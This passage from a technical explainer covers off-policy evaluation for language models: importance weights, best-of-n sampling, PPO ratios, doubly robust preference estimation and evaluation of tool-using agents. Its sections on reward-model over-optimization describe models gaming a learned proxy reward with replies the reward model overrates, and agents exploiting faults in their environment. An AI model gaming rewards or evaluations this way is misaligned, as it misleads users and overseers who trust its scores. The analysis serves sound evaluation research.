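| 1% | 33 | 1 | 41 | ±0.043 |
| 5% | 167 | 5 | 206 | ±0.020 |
| 10% | 333 | 10 | 411 | ±0.014 |
| 20% | 667 | 20 | 822 | ±0.011 |

If the shop randomizes 1%, it loses few purchases but can't tell whether the target policy would reduce sales. At 5%, it loses about 1% of its 533 purchases and can typically detect the reduction. It should still expect only about three purchases after C, so more records would be safer.

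For evaluating a single candidate, randomizing 10% of customers has little advantage over an ordinary trial. Giving the target policy to 370 customers would lose about 11 purchases and estimate the change to within about 0.016, and randomizing 10% would do much the same. But the randomized records can also be used to evaluate policies trained later. The shop must store the probability with which each choice was made and follow the randomized customers until their outcomes are known.

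More options require more randomization. With 30 notifications instead of three, randomizing 10% of assignments would send C to only about 33 customers in 10,000. In medicine, some options are too dangerous to choose at random, so evaluators can't use this method to learn about policies that include them.

Off-policy evaluation is harder for long sequences because the weights multiply with each decision. In the Wordle study, 15% of guesses were random, but with 156 words to choose from, each word was guaranteed a probability of only about 0.001. A policy that always chose words the logging policy picked only at random could have a weight of about 1,000 after one guess and a million after two. More than half of all five-guess games would contain at least one random guess, yet the log was still inadequate for evaluating the exploiting policies. Randomly assigning a few complete games to the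 candidate policy avoids multiplying the weights, but it requires running that policy.

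## Does this work for language models trained against a learned reward?

The language model in the Wordle study chose each guess from 156 words. A chatbot's reply may be hundreds of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

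For language models, the logging policy is the model that wrote the recorded replies, and the target policy is the newly trained model. The proxy is the reward model's score. The outcome is what people think of the reply or, for mathematics and code, whether the answer is correct. Propensities are usually easier to obtain than they are for human decisions, because a language model calculates a probability for every token it writes.

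### One reply or five hundred tokens

We can treat the whole reply as one action, or treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The weight is the same either way. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so, as *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes, the ratio for the reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

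Treating the reply as a single action therefore doesn't stop the weights from growing with length. If the average squared ratio is only 1.01 per token, the effective sample size for a log of 500-token replies is 0.7% of the number of replies.

Landesberg and Narayan found effective samples below 1% for all their changed systems. They also reran the logging model with the same instructions and a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1, giving an effective sample of 100%, but the effective sample was 26%. They had calculated the probabilities afterwards by feeding recorded replies back into the models, and they suspect that the text was sometimes split into different tokens or that the provider's servers gave inconsistent numbers.

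They then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the score from a cheap language model judge. This raised the effective sample above 80% for every system, yet the estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Part of the problem was that the logs were missing kinds of reply that the new systems give, and making the weights more even can't add them. For each new system, they defined a region containing 90% of its replies, and for the three changed systems only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell inside it.

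Running each new system on the old prompts worked much better. Landesberg and Narayan scored the fresh replies with the judge, then used a small set of expensive labels and the length of each reply to convert the scores into predicted outcomes. This ranked 94% of pairs correctly and needed no weights. The method is practical because generating text is cheap and developers don't have to show the replies to users. It still faces the surrogacy problem of getting from the judge's score to the outcome. In this benchmark the outcome was a score from GPT-5, so the 94% doesn't measure agreement with people.

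### Why the ratios used in training don't evaluate a policy

Developers also use importance ratios during training. They update the model several times on the same batch of its replies, and use the ratios to adjust for how much the model has changed since it wrote them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, gives each token only its own ratio, which ignores how likely the updated model was to write the preceding text. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that this biases the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. PPO also clips the ratios, so a token stops influencing the update once its ratio is too far from 1. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual limit as 0.1 to 0.2 away from 1.

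These are reasonable ways to keep training stable. Each new batch comes from the updated model, so the ratios start near 1 again and the bias has little time to build up. But the bias matters a great deal in an evaluation that compares the final model with the original. In the shop example, even a cap of 3 made clicks appear to fall when they had more than doubled, and PPO's limits are much tighter.

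Another algorithm, GSPO, replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the correct weight for the reply is 145, but the geometric mean is 1.01. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this correction is biased, and proposes weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. This weight is unbiased for the token's part of the gradient, for the same reason as per-decision weighting, and has lower variance than the full product. It can still grow very large towards the end of a long reply.

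### Best-of-n sampling

One way of optimizing against a reward model is much easier to evaluate. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws *n* replies from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *u* be a reply's rank fraction, the share of the original model's replies to the same prompt that score no higher. The kept reply has a rank fraction of at most *u* only if all *n* replies do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the weight:

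w = n uⁿ⁻¹.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this result for continuous scores. The formula contains no token probabilities, so long replies add no difficulty. The weight never exceeds *n*. Overlap is automatic because the original model wrote every reply the system can keep.

The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), which also follows from a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The chi-squared divergence is therefore (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the effective share of the sample is (2n − 1)/n². The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

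Suppose that people rate 30% of the lowest-scoring replies as good, and that this share rises steadily with rank to 89% just below the top 2%. The top 2% are replies that the reward model overrates, perhaps ones that are long, confident and wrong, and people rate only 10% of them as good. Without selection, people rate 58% of replies as good.

| Replies drawn (*n*) | KL divergence | Effective share of the sample | Kept replies rated good |
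|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 43.8% | 72% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.1% | 65% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.2% | 10% |

The same reward model helps when selection is mild and does harm when selection is strong. A developer could discover this using only labelled replies from the original model. With 10,000 labels, the estimate for n = 64 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is easily small enough to show the decline, but at n = 1,000 the effective sample is only 20 replies.

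A reply's rank can't be determined from a log with one reply per prompt, but the developer can draw more replies from the original model and score them. The extra replies don't need labels. The same labels can be used for every *n*, and for any reward model that wasn't trained on them. Testing only n = 64 would take fewer labels if the developer ran best-of-64 and labeled the kept replies, since about 310 of those labels give roughly the same precision as 10,000 labels on unselected replies.

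The bounds for correlated proxies apply here too. If scores are roughly normally distributed, best-of-4 is guaranteed to improve the outcome when score and outcome have a correlation above 0.42 among the original model's replies. The same guarantee requires a correlation above 0.76 for best-of-16 and above 0.91 for best-of-64.

The weight formula changes if the model often gives the same reply, as it may with one-word answers. The probability of keeping a particular reply is Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ, where *F* is the probability that the original model's reply scores no higher and F₋ the probability that it scores lower. A top-scoring answer that the model gives 30% of the time has a weight of 3.3 under best-of-16, instead of 16. The usual KL formula overstates the divergence in these cases, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator for such cases.

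### An estimator for every n at once

If a developer has *N* scored and labelled replies to a prompt, she doesn't need to draw groups of *n* at random. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a project on answering questions with a web browser, average over all possible groups:

V̂ₙ = Σᵢ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] Y₍ᵢ₎, for i from n to N.

Here Y₍ᵢ₎ is the outcome of the reply with the *i*-th lowest score, and C(N, n) is the number of possible groups of *n* replies from the *N*. The fraction is the share of those groups in which that reply scores highest.

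Suppose four replies, ordered from lowest to highest score, have human ratings of 2, 6, 8 and 4, which average 5. Of the six possible pairs, the second reply has the higher score in one, the third in two and the fourth in three, so best-of-2 has an expected rating of (6 + 16 + 12)/6 ≈ 5.7. Best-of-3 gives 5 and best-of-4 gives 4. The estimate is unbiased for each *n*, but it would be very noisy with so few replies, so in practice the developer averages it over many prompts.

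Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of human ratings. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to *n* = 64, where people preferred the selected answer to an unselected one 68% of the time. They expected the second model to overestimate human preference at large enough *n*, because selection that strong also favors answers that the second model overrates.

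The labels can also evaluate the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. That policy weights each reply by e^(βr) divided by the average of e^(βr), where *r* is the score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. But these weights can become much larger than those of best-of-n. With normally distributed scores and the same KL divergence as best-of-64, the effective share would be 0.2%, compared with 3.1% for best-of-64. Real training may also end far from the ideal policy, in which case evaluating the trained model requires the full token weights or fresh replies.

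### Measurements of over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured curves of this kind in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded the gold model's score.

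The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gains fitted two formulas:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the amount of data. In the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For example, if the gold score peaked at best-of-16, it would return to its starting value at about best-of-4,200. This decline is much slower than in our invented example. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes the good fit more convincing.

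Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe limit found for one method doesn't automatically apply to the other. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though this result might depend on the experiment's settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

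Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine the amount of data more closely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each, using Nakano and colleagues' estimator. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons gives half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

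Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why more data helps so slowly. Comparing replies can at best identify the best one among them, and the expected maximum of *m* normally distributed values grows only as √(2 log m). The KL divergence *K* sets a second limit of √(2K) standard deviations. The theory therefore suggests letting *K* grow in proportion to log M, but for the smallest proxies the data were insufficient to distinguish growth with log M from growth with √(log M). The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels, but they did not test it with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

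Both studies treat the gold model as correct by definition. If it gives long replies higher scores than they deserve, a proxy with the same bias looks accurate, and the harm to real users doesn't appear in the curve. Reaching the peaks also depends on stopping optimization at the right point. The researchers could find that point because they had gold scores for every reply, whereas a developer would need outcome labels.

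### Doubly robust alignment

Xu and colleagues estimate how often people would prefer a new model's reply to one from the original model. Their data consist of pairs of recorded replies, each with a human choice. The new model writes a fresh reply to each prompt, and a preference model predicts the probability that it beats each recorded reply. The average of these predictions is a direct estimate. To correct it, they add

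½ (w₁ − w₂)(Z − ĝ),

where *Z* is 1 if the person preferred the first recorded reply and 0 otherwise, ĝ is the predicted probability of that choice, and w₁ and w₂ are the two replies' importance weights. Suppose the model predicted 0.6, the person chose the first reply, and the weights are 2 and 0.5. The correction is ½ × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. It is positive because people liked the first reply more than predicted, and the new model is more likely than the old one to write it.

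The estimator was tested on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. The true preference rate for the new model was 0.681. In some runs, random numbers replaced the preference model's predictions to make them wrong. In some, the original model's probabilities were made wrong by taking them from a version without fine-tuning. With both wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. With either one right, the error was much smaller, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

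Xu and colleagues also train models to maximize this estimate, with a KL penalty. In their theory, the loss from an inaccurate reward model is multiplied by the error in the original model's probabilities, whereas PPO incurs the full loss. The theory assumes the weights have an upper limit, which could be enormous for long replies. In practice, the researchers clip the weights to keep training stable, which removes part of the correction, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

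On summarizing Reddit posts, the method won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of direct preference optimization, which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. On general dialogue, the version with a standard preference model beat PPO 57% of the time. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and its preferences are weaker evidence than human judgement.

### Agents that use tools

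A language-model agent takes many actions, such as searching a site, opening a page and clicking a button. The text of each action adds more ratios to the trajectory's weight.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on four benchmarks involving question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. When half of a new agent's actions were random, the logarithm of a trajectory's weight reached a magnitude of 18 to 35, depending on the benchmark. A logarithm of 18 means a weight of about 66 million.

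The researchers usually compared five versions of an agent, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. They ranked the versions by estimated value and checked the ranking against results from the real environment.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
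| Self-normalized importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Learned world model | 0.82 |

Importance sampling tended to rank the versions in reverse order. Self-normalization seems to do better, but Liu and colleagues attribute some of its positive correlations to ties, which arose when the computer rounded very small weights to zero.

The paper's own method trains a world model on the log to simulate how the environment responds. The new agent then acts inside the simulation, so the evaluation needs no importance weights. The result is promising, but most of the correlations come from only five points, and the 95% interval for one household-task comparison runs from −0.91 to 1. Noticing that random actions harm an agent is also easier than choosing between two competent agents. And if a new agent has learned to exploit a fault in the real environment, a simulator trained on logs without that behaviour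 may not reproduce the fault.

Evaluators can make the weights manageable by defining actions more coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates only the coach's choice of tool and style at each turn, not its exact words. The researchers capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. But they had to estimate the logging probabilities, and their estimates for tools differed from the observed frequencies by 16 percentage points on average. They also treated each turn as a separate decision, which misses delayed effects, and they don't claim an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-term value.
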